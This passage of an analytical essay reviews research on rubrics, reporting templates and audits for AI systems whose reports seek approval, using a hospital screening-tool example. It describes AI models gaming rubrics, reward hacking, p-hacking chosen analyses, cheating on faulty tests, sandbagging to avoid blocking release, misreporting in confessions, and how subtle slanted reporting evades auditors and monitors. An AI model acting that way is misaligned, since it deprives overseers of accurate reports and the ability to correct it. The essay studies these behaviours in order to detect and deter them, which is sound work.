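Even the repaired rubrics failed to favour the better answer in nearly a quarter of the pairs. The ability of the model that writes the rubric may also matter more than the attack. On JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's repaired rubrics scored 73.6%, while unattacked first drafts from a stronger model, GLM-5.1, scored 85.4%. Attack and repair raised GLM-5.1's score by only 0.9 points. On the other two benchmarks, though, Flash-Lite's repaired rubrics beat GLM-5.1's first drafts.

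### Hiding criteria and tying them together

Developers can also change how a rubric determines the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, from the reward at each training step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 10 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of ten criteria. Under the full rubric, both lead by 10. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both lead by 5 on average, but the first leads by either 10 or 0, while the second usually leads by between 3 and 7. A model should therefore learn more slowly from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of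 their results.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged answers to questions outside the training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores differed much less, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Nearly every result comes from a single training run.

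Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If two criteria set the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. When Yang, Guo and colleagues grouped such criteria and dropped them together, the stronger judge's scores rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

A hospital board could publish 40 possible questions and choose ten of them after the AI system has submitted its report. That would discourage the system from preparing only the flattering answers. But the board still couldn't ask about anything the 40 questions leave out.

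*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that when a rubric adds up points, a model can make up for missing the one vital criterion by meeting several easy ones. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a model trained with this scoring replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

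The paper's alternative, a protocol-level rubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out an emergency. With $q_i = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $W_k$ as the total weight of group $k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group consists of urgent referral, fluids and taking the temperature, each with a weight of 1. An answer that omits the referral would score two out of three if the points were added, but zero under the grouped rule. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", and an answer that triggers it gets no credit for that group.

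The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. Coverage is the score on case-specific criteria, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
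| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from a judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The protocol-level rubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost in ordinary rubric training, leaving the model 17.3 points below where it started. The gap remains because the reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can still earn points. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Both scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not clinicians. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna disagreed about whether the protocol-level model was better than the untrained one.

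The last row of the table suggests that grouping is not essential. A judge who read the whole list and gave one score did about as well, probably because no criterion then earned points on its own. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to what their rubrics left out and to the rubrics' bias towards rewarding things for being present. These results show that the way a list combines scores can also reward bad answers, even when the criteria stay the same.

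### Revising criteria as the system changes

A rubric that suits a model early in training may not suit it later. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) alternated between training a model and revising its rubric. They first showed that judges often give credit for content that isn't there. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit, deleting everything that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits it had given before, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%.

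MetaRubric therefore has the judge score, for each criterion, whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often misses and rewrites vague criteria. It keeps a rewrite only if the new wording agrees better with a reference panel and preserves the original requirement.

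On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with known answers, MetaRubric's accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than that of standard training with an unchanging judge, depending on the model. These figures don't depend on a judge's opinion. However, the best of three other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric, so revising the criteria may not account for much of the gain. On the three open-ended tests, which GPT-5.5 judged, MetaRubric scored 1.3 to 3.8 points higher than standard training. Each figure comes from one training run.

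Fan and Yoon also retrained a model from the start using only the finished rubric. Its score on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, rose from 8.8 to 9.0, while the full method reached 13.0. On a test about dental X-rays, the finished rubric recovered about a fifth of the full method's gain. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because each one matched the errors the model was making at the time. If so, a template shaped by one system's errors may not fit another system well.

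Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, applied a similar idea to an agent's harness, the software around the model that manages its tools and memory. Their system, RuHarness, derives criteria from the agent's failures and uses them to decide what to change in the harness. Criteria lose priority once the agent stops making the mistakes they describe. The benchmark's own evaluators scored the results on tasks that had played no part in the process:

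| Version | Average score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 44.2% |
| RuHarness with its first criteria frozen | 44.4% |
| RuHarness without criteria | 45.8% |
| Best rival method | 49.2% |
| Full RuHarness | 53.7% |

Frozen criteria did slightly worse than no criteria, perhaps because they kept directing attention to problems the agent had already solved. But the agent had nothing to gain from gaming the criteria, because RuHarness kept a change only if it improved performance on a separate set of tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that up-to-date criteria help with diagnosis, but not that they are hard to exploit.

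### Can a weaker attacker certify a template?

RubricArmor treats a rubric as finished when its attacks stop leading to changes, but three rounds without a change are weak evidence that no gaps remain. If an attack had a 30% chance of success in each round, all three rounds would still fail about a third of the time.

More attempts help, but only to a limited extent. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the chance that a single attack of that kind succeeds is probably below 1%. But a 1% success rate is enough for a presenter that can try hundreds of drafts. The estimate also holds only for a presenter that searches in the same way as the attacker. For example, in *Complex Questionnaires*, the questions about books halved the success rate of one dishonest agent but did nothing to stop another that could detect slightly more complicated patterns.

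A weaker attacker can show that a template has gaps, but not that a stronger presenter will find none. However, the attacker can work for months with human help, while the presenter may have only one chance to submit a report and may never learn why the board rejected it. These advantages could make up for a modest difference in ability, but probably not a large one.

A board could learn more by attacking the same template with several models of increasing ability. If each model found gaps that the weaker ones had missed, the next model probably would too, but if the strongest found nothing new, the board would have some reason to trust the template with the next model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried RubricArmor with five different models, but each attacked and repaired its own rubrics, so the results don't show whether a stronger model could break a weaker one's finished rubric.

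A copy of the presenter might be the most informative attacker, since it would have the same abilities. But a system that expects to gain from a later approval has a reason to withhold its best trick. Developers could reduce this risk by training the copy with a reward for each gap it finds in the template.

Using a single model for every role creates another weakness. In RubricArmor's standard version, Flash-Lite writes the rubric, attacks it, judges the fault, and repairs and reviews the criteria. If two attackers each independently overlook 20% of the gaps in a template, only 4% of the gaps escape both, but two copies of one model may overlook the same 20%.

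Attacking a reporting template also takes more preparation than attacking a rubric for answers. Anyone who knows some geography can tell that an answer placing Paris in Asia is wrong. But a reader can find the fault in the two sentences about the screening tool only by comparing them with the trial's record, so an attacker would need realistic records and an agreed verdict on each.

### Fixing the claims before the prose

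Some designs take choices away from the presenter instead of trying to anticipate every abuse. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called claim-locked reporting. An analysis program first computes the results, and fixed rules turn them into a list of claims, each with its source, numbers, direction of effect and strongest permitted wording. An automatic auditor then checks every claim for known statistical risks. If it flags one, the software can weaken the permitted wording or ban the claim, but it can never strengthen the wording. Fixed code prints the numbers and tables, and a language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

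The paper illustrates this with a brain-scan study of obesity. The main analysis found that 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between obese and normal-weight participants. Only 8 remained after adjustment for body mass index. Since the researchers had used body mass index to define the two groups, reporting only the first number would suggest an effect of obesity separate from weight. The software therefore puts both numbers into one claim, requires cautious wording and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

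Fan, Li and colleagues compared claim-locked reporting with a template in which fixed code also printed the numbers but the language model chose which findings to print. Repeated runs of the comparison template on the same results produced reports that had only 61.1% of their numbers in common. Claim-locked reporting raised this overlap by 37.4 percentage points for brain-scan reports and 20.5 points for clinical trials. These figures came from an automatic count, but human reviewers who didn't know which method had produced each text found similar trends in whether reports kept the right direction of effect and avoided overstatement.

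Consistent reporting can still be unfair, as when a system always reports results from only the best hospital site. The protection depends on who writes the rules for selecting claims. If the AI system or its vendor writes them, the presenter still chooses what to report, but at an earlier stage.

If an independent statistician wrote the rules for reporting on the screening tool, they might lock one claim so that it had to give the missed cases as 8 and 6, include the confidence interval, and conclude nothing stronger than "the trial does not settle whether the tool catches more disease". The system could no longer present the 25% fall in missed cases as an achievement. But it would still write the connecting sentences, and it could put "the usual price of vigilance" in one of them. The models in *JANUS* slanted their summaries mainly through this kind of wording.

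*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) also treats the strength and scope of a claim as things to set explicitly, and argues that these limits should cover implied claims as well as literal ones. That is the right goal, but fixed rules can't easily enforce it because what a sentence implies depends partly on the reader.

Locked claims also cannot supply an analysis that nobody ran. In the obesity example, the software could correct the first number because someone had already included the adjusted analysis.

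### Committing before the model exists

Preregistration works because researchers commit to a plan before the data exist. It stops working when a language model produces the data, for example by classifying documents. The researcher can try one prompt after another, then "preregister" the one that gives the desired result.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, restore the protection by having researchers commit to a model that nobody has released yet. Researchers choose the prompts, settings and analysis using current models, register them along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the study on the first eligible model released.

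They tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The answer was presumably none, because the reviews predate public chatbots. The second was how often food diaries from two consecutive days showed fewer calories on the second day, and the answer was about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, which gave them many chances of a false result, defined as at least 3% AI reviews or at least 53% lower-calorie second days.

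| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Did not recur on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Recurred on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all valid tests that gave a false result | 12% | 24% |

The last row, a count from the paper's full results, helps interpret the others. In the diary task, a combination that had produced a false result on one model was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next (27% versus 24%). The commitment therefore removed almost all the benefit of searching, and most of the remaining false results occurred because the threshold was easy to cross. In the peer-review task, a false result on one model still roughly doubled the chance of one on the next.

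Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven combinations had given false results on the last model before the registration, and six of them did not on the first eligible model afterwards. When the researchers simulated a cheat who chose the combination most likely to carry over, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of false results, and at least 50% when all the models came from one company. In the diary task, it detected real effects about as often as a repeat on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

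The commitment matters more than whether the model is new. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result with at least one of the eleven combinations, so a researcher who waited for a new model and then searched the combinations could still have found a false result.

The evidence covers only two simple classification tasks with 100 items each. A determined researcher could also register many plans and publish only the one that worked, unless a public registry exposes the rest. And committing to an analysis doesn't control how the presenter later describes the result. Still, it constrains choices that are made before anyone fills in a reporting template. The hospital board could require the AI system to fix the comparison, the main outcome and the stopping rule before the first patient enters the trial. That would rule out stopping halfway, when missed cases were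 down 60%.

### A designer with no stake in approval

Whoever writes a template can choose fields that make an AI system look good without breaking any rule. A vendor that writes a hospital's template for reporting on the vendor's own system might require the number of serious cases caught but include no field for false alarms. A designer who gains nothing from the system's approval has no reason to do this.

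Medicine has a well-developed version of independent design called the core outcome set, a minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report. A panel of researchers, clinicians and often patients agrees on the list, so the sponsor of a trial can't choose only the outcomes on which its treatment does well. In the early 1990s, rheumatologists agreed on a core set for rheumatoid arthritis that included swollen joints, pain and physical function. A company whose drug reduces swelling but not pain is expected to report both outcomes.

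That set didn't include fatigue. Patients first took part in the conferences of OMERACT, the international group that develops outcome measures in rheumatology, in 2002. They stressed how much fatigue affected them, and the group later recommended that trials measure it too. The original experts had left fatigue out because they underestimated its importance, not because they had anything to gain. Including patients corrected that mistake, which suggests that a design panel needs people with different knowledge as well as people without a stake.

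Presenters also have a strong incentive to influence an independent designer. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets US accounting standards, requires its members to cut ties with their former employers. In 1993 it proposed that companies count the stock options they gave employees as a cost. These options let employees buy shares later at a fixed price, and under the existing rules most companies recorded no cost for them. Companies lobbied hard against the proposal, and in 1994 the Senate passed a non-binding resolution opposing it by 88 votes to 9. The board dropped this requirement and let companies disclose the cost in a note to their accounts instead of subtracting it from profit. It did not require companies to subtract the cost until 2004, after the Enron scandal.

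For a decade, companies could report a profit that complied with the standard but left out a real cost. A careful investor could find the cost in the notes, but companies had fought to keep it out of the headline figure. The board was vulnerable to political pressure even though its members had no personal stake. AI developers may have similar influence over templates for their own systems, especially if they fund the designers or are the only ones with the necessary expertise.

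Even a designer who resists all pressure has to publish the template, and presenters can then adapt to it. Nobody behind CONSORT gains from the approval of the invented screening tool, yet the two misleading sentences satisfy a template modelled on CONSORT. A capable presenter exploits whatever choices the template's fields leave open, even when an independent party selected those fields.

Independence can help more when the report's reader is independent, as well as the template's author. In November 2026, METR, an outside organization, found that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated the acceleration of the company's research. Checking that the report had every required section would not have revealed this. A reader needs other evidence about the pace of research to compare with the report, so the work is closer to auditing than to designing a template. The finding doesn't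 show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, or how common such understatements are.

### Which premises the replies weaken

Attacking a template before use mainly weakens the premise that patches only move the problem, since RubricArmor produced better rubrics with hardly any extra criteria. It doesn't refute the premise that every usable template has gaps in a rich domain, because a stronger presenter may find gaps the attacker missed. Dropout and grouped criteria only partly weaken the premise that pressure towards approval selects for misleading reports, since quality still fell as training went on in both experiments.

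Locked claims and early commitments weaken that premise more directly by leaving the presenter fewer reports to choose from. A report can still mislead when the locked claims don't determine the verdict, as in the hospital board's decision.

A template written by an independent party has fewer gaps, because it lacks the ones a presenter would have put there on purpose, but the pressure to exploit the remaining gaps is just as strong. Having an independent reader with separate evidence doesn't change any of the argument's premises, so compliance with the template is still weak evidence. That matters less, though, because the overseer has better evidence to rely on.

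## Auditing AI systems that propose their own templates

A hospital board and its outside advisers may not know which results matter most for a new kind of screening tool. The AI system that ran the trial has every patient's results, so it may detect that most false alarms led to a biopsy, or that staff at one site used the tool differently. The board could ask the system to propose the template for its own report. That template would cover some things an independent designer would not know to include. But the system would then be choosing which fields to report on, which is largely what templates exist to prevent.

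### Choosing fields before and after the results

Suppose the system can choose among 20 independent measures of performance and the tool makes no difference to any of them. Each measure has a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A system that has seen the results can propose a template built around whichever measure passed. The report will then comply fully, and every entry will be true. If the measures were independent, the system would have a 26% chance of finding two that passed. Real measures overlap, which lowers the chances of finding one or two, but the chance of finding at least one will usually stay well above 5%.

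If the system has to name one measure before the results exist, its chance of a false success falls to 5%, because it can't know which measure will look good by chance. But it can still use what it knows about the tool to propose only fields in which the tool will probably look good, so the board still needs somebody else to add the fields in which the tool is likely to look bad.

Registering a template "before the results" means much less in experiments on AI agents than in a trial with 2,000 patients, which nobody can repeat in an afternoon. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another run takes seconds and costs pennies. The 600 registered runs in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, took two days and cost $14.23, or about 2.4 cents each. At that price, an agent could run a study privately,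 work out which template suits the results, register that template and run the study again.

Vaccaro shows how widely results can vary across such a search. A simulation tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just mentioned. It covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as proof that the finding was robust.

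A private first run isn't always a problem. If the registered run uses fresh, independent data, the first run was just a pilot, and a lucky result has only a 5% chance of recurring. But if both runs use the same model and prompts, any quirk of that combination will probably recur. A system that registers a single measure, secretly runs the study 20 times and reports the best run has a 64% chance of getting at least one lucky result to report.

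John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns make it more necessary, since cost no longer discourages people from searching. A harder objection is that researchers could explore widely and then preregister only what worked. Vaccaro therefore proposes a template in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried in pilots and attest that data collection hasn't begun, but concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie. If an AI system runs on machines that its overseer controls, the overseer can check the logs to see how many times the system ran the study, instead of relying on the attestation.

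### When an audit makes gaming unprofitable

Defenders of self-proposed templates can reply that the overseer doesn't have to close every gap. An audit, which checks a report against the record or a fresh computation, only has to make gaming a bad bet. Let $a$ be the probability that the overseer audits a report, $d$ the probability that an audit detects gaming, $F$ the penalty and $g$ what the presenter gains by gaming. Gaming doesn't pay if

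$$a \times d \times F > g$$

The penalty $F$ includes any gain that the presenter loses when caught. In 1968 Gary Becker analysed crime as a similar gamble, whose appeal depends on the chance and size of the punishment. In 1979 Robert Townsend studied lenders who have to pay to learn a borrower's true income. In his model, lenders save money by checking only the borrowers who say they can't repay, because a borrower who repays in full has nothing to gain from lying. A hospital board could likewise audit only favourable reports, since a system that gains from approval has little reason to make its tool look worse.

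Suppose the system gains 10 units from gaming and the penalty is 100. If the board audits 20% of reports and each audit has an 80% chance of detecting gaming, the expected penalty is 16, more than the system gains. The table shows what happens as detection gets harder.

| Chance that an audit detects gaming | Expected penalty with 20% of reports audited | Share of reports the board must audit to deter gaming |
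|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | More than 12.5% |
| 40% | 8 | More than 25% |
| 20% | 4 | More than 50% |
| 8% | 1.6 | Impossible, even with every report audited |

Of these terms, detection is the most likely to fall as presenters become more capable, because it depends on how the auditor's ability compares with the presenter's. The board sets the audit rate and the penalty, and the gain depends mainly on what approval is worth. A clumsy system invents a number, which anyone who repeats the calculation will find. A more capable one chooses a flattering comparison, enters true figures and gives a sensible reason for each choice, so the auditor has to realise that a better comparison was available. Auditors can use better models too, and repeating a calculation works equally well however capable the presenter is, so detection falls mostly for gaming that involves no wrong numbers.

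Even if each audit is unlikely to detect gaming, audits can still catch a system that games many reports. If a system games 100 reports, the board audits 20% of them and each audit has an 8% chance of detecting the gaming, the board has about an 80% chance of catching at least one, provided the audits don't all share one blind spot. It could then reopen every earlier report by the same model, which would make the penalty much larger.

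Raising the penalty also hurts honest systems if audits sometimes falsely accuse them. Suppose 20% of reports are audited and 5% of audits of honest reports end in a false accusation. With a penalty of 100, an honest system loses an average of 1 unit per report. With a penalty of 1,000 it loses 10, as much as a dishonest system could gain by gaming.

The board can also direct its audits to the work that needs them most, such as open-ended research. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 105 cases of reward hacking across 17 models when nobody had told the agents to cheat. The rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrowly specified ones.

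For a model, unlike a company, a penalty is a number that developers subtract from the reward during training, which makes the penalized behaviour less likely in future. A model pays no fines and may not remember getting caught. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of cheating by models that write code, shows why the size of the penalty matters. Some problems had visible tests that no honest solution could pass. On these, under one penalty setting, a cheating answer still received a reward of 0.56 and a failing one about −0.08, so cheating remained the best choice. In runs with a penalty weight of 10, models cheated 0.3% of the time with one detector and 1.2% with another, which relied on the model's own reports. The second detector also imposed large penalties on honest solutions.

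A penalty in training discourages only the gaming that the audit detects. As with patches, the model may then learn to game in ways that nobody notices. After training, a penalty on the developer, such as a lost contract, might do more good than one aimed at the model, because the developer can train the next model differently.

### Running the agent again

An overseer can measure selective reporting without asking the agent whether it searched for a good result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked AI agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. A test fixed in advance would have produced a significant result in about 5%.

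Their remedy, selective replay, starts by saving the code for the agent's chosen analysis. The auditor runs this code on many random subsamples of the data, which takes little compute, and marks a subsample as favourable if the result is at least as significant as the original. The auditor then resets the agent, gives it the original prompt with one of the subsamples, and records whether it picks the same analysis again. Over many replays, an agent that chooses its analysis on the merits will pick it about equally often on favourable and other subsamples, while an agent that chooses based on the results will pick it more often on the favourable ones.

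Let $u$ be the p-value the agent reported, meaning the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. If the agent picks the same analysis with frequency $s_1$ on favourable subsamples and $s_0$ on the others, the corrected p-value is

$$p = \frac{u\,s_1}{u\,s_1 + (1-u)\,s_0}$$

When the two frequencies are equal, the corrected p-value equals the reported one, $u$. In one test, GPT-6-Luna analysed data from a well-known 1994 study of fast-food restaurants after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. It could choose among many reasonable analyses, and it reported that employment had risen by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected p-value could be as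 high as 0.052, so the finding no longer clearly passes the 5% threshold.

The method worked well in cases where Gunsilius and colleagues knew the right answer. The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's findings were significant before and after the correction.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | After replay | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | About 5% |
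| Real data from three studies, with a fake treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | About 5% |
| Simulated trials, smaller real effect | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, larger real effect | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the excess false findings, but also many true ones when the effect was small. An overseer who already knows the right question should therefore still specify the test beforehand.

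Agents' own accounts were a poor substitute. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna described its extra regressions in its log as a "breadth check", but on favourable subsamples it chose its reported analysis about 2.4 times as often as it did overall. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but their counts varied widely. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay correction gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In the simulated trials with no effect, agents never used the corrected p-value as the headline one.

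Replay is slow, because choosing an analysis can take an agent many thousands of times as long as running it. The simulated trials needed up to 640 replays each, and the minimum-wage study needed 3,000. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method gave no estimate and treated the finding as not significant. Rare events are also a problem, since the screening trial had only 14 missed cases among 2,000 patients and a subsample of 200 would contain one or two.

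Gunsilius and colleagues also assume, under the name "Trust your agent", that the agent accurately describes its analysis and correctly judges whether two analyses match. They suggest having a better model review the matches when the agent is weak. An agent trying to defeat the audit might give false descriptions. The board also can't determine from a corrected p-value whether the system measured the right thing or described it fairly.

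### Testing the finding on later data

Testing the finding takes much less effort than testing the agent. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had a coding agent look for a better way to combine professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent could edit only one script. A fixed program scored each version, and a log recorded all 661 attempts across three separate searches. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then tested each final rule on them once.

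The table gives each rule's forecast error relative to a simple average of the forecasts, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Search | Error on the data used in the search | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

Two of the three rules kept an advantage, though a smaller one. Anyone who saw only the first column would have preferred the third rule to the first and ended up with forecasts worse than the simple average. With only 36 quarters of later data, none of the improvements was statistically significant. Shin also warns that a language model may have learned something about the later period in training, even if the data weren't in its files.

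Shin's instructions told the agent to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. All three searches eventually went beyond tuning. The log shows when this happened and in which direction, which the final scores alone would not show. Logging doesn't force an agent to follow written instructions, but it lets the overseer see where the agent stopped following them.

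The hospital board could withhold one site's data until the system had proposed its template and analysis. At the average rates in the trial, a site with 250 patients in each arm would have about 12 false alarms without the tool and 30 with it, enough to confirm that false alarms rise. But it would have only about two missed cases in each arm, too few to determine whether the tool catches more disease.

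### Having another model read the record

An overseer can have another language model read the logs. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build other agents and had Claude Opus 4.6 audit each finished run. The auditor could open every file from the run, including the code and logs, and had to support its verdict with evidence.

To test the auditor, the researchers withheld an access key that the agents needed, which created strong pressure to cheat. The agents broke the rules in seven of eight runs and found a valid solution in the other. The auditor's verdict matched a human's in all eight runs.

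That is encouraging but weak evidence. An auditor that was right only 69% of the time would still get eight out of eight about one time in 20, and an auditor that flagged every run as cheating would have scored seven. Only one of the eight runs was valid, so the test gives almost no information about false accusations. The violations were also clear, whereas a misleading report may contain no violation at all. In ordinary runs the auditor flagged five more cases, but other safeguards had already stopped all five from raising the agents' scores.

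### Asking the presenter to confess

An overseer can also try to reward honest reporting. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. The model therefore writes its own template after finishing the work, which is normally the worst time to let a presenter write one.

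The way the confession is rewarded makes this more reasonable. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, including whether the list of goals is complete, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on the main answer can therefore keep that reward and get more for admitting that it cheated.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher unless the model misbehaved every time.

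Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance. Cheating then has the higher expected reward for the main answer. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but a model that confesses honestly can show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing has the higher expected reward.

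In one supporting experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. But the model's confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure.

With subtler gaming, the odds can instead favor silence. Suppose the judge would notice a slanted comparison in 1 of 100 cases if the model kept quiet, but would misunderstand or reject an honest explanation of it in 10 of 100. The model is then safer not mentioning the comparison, perhaps while admitting some minor fault. The two misleading sentences to the hospital board are closer to this case than to a false word count, which anyone can check once the model points it out.

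Barak and colleagues found that training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour in most of their tests, but apparently less likely in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In most of the failed confessions on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out its reason, which was to avoid a high score that would have stopped its developers from releasing it. A confession may therefore be more reliable about what a system did than about its reasons.

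Other research suggests that honest self-reports depend heavily on training. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, agents worked on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the instructions. Three models cheated in 264 of 360 runs and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of those. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examined models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow examples. Models then trained to self-report could describe the broader behaviour, while models without that training gave no correct reports.

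Results were less encouraging when researchers asked models to describe their own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' direct predictions of their own behaviour correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and that the models understated harmful behaviour. Predicting behaviour is harder than describing a task the model has just finished, so this is only partial evidence against confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates varied greatly with the hidden behaviour and the wording of the question. One control model confessed in detail to a behaviour that nobody had planted.

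Because false confessions occur, an overseer should treat a confession as a lead and check it against the record. Checking one admitted fault takes much less work than searching a whole project, so honest confessions could raise the detection rate with little extra effort. Confession training might change how a model does its main work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting honest reporting in a separate add-on that stays off while the model works.

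Outside training, it is hard to keep the rewards separate, because the board may reject the tool over what the system confesses. A habit of honesty learned in training might persist despite that risk, but a system that plans for approval would have a reason to suppress that habit.

### Is an audit just another template?

Like a template, an audit follows a procedure that a capable presenter could learn to satisfy. The auditor in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* works from a list of kinds of cheating, which Lu and colleagues publish. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might respond honestly to their questions "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". If every audit is another finite template, each one seems to need an audit of its own, without end.

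An audit can deter gaming even if it is incomplete. The presenter can exploit a gap in a template every time, but gaming that faces a moderate chance of detection may not be worth the risk. This deterrent fails if the presenter knows exactly what the audit overlooks, because auditing more often won't catch reports that exploit those omissions.

An audit escapes the regress to the extent that it uses evidence the presenter doesn't control.

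| Kind of audit | Evidence the presenter doesn't control | Gaming that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Selective replay | The agent's choices on random subsamples | False descriptions of the analysis, slanted wording |
| Later holdout | Data that arrive after the search | A measure that flatters the tool in any data |
| Auditing agent | Files and logs from the run | A misleading choice that looks like ordinary work |
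| Confession | None until someone checks it | Silence about a fault the judge wouldn't find |

Access to the record lets the auditor follow up on things that no template mentions. For example, an auditor who reads the files of the two hospitals with 120 false alarms can see that one used blood tests and the other biopsies. But access doesn't help with a comparison that the system never ran, and it helps little if the system writes its own logs and can leave things out.

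Random checks prevent the presenter from preparing only the parts that the auditor will see. If 5% of the decisions in a project were slanted, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the project contained a thousand decisions or a million. If the project's conclusion depended on a single decision among 10,000, such as which comparison to run, the same sample would include it only 0.6% of the time. An auditor should therefore always examine the few choices that matter most and sample the rest.

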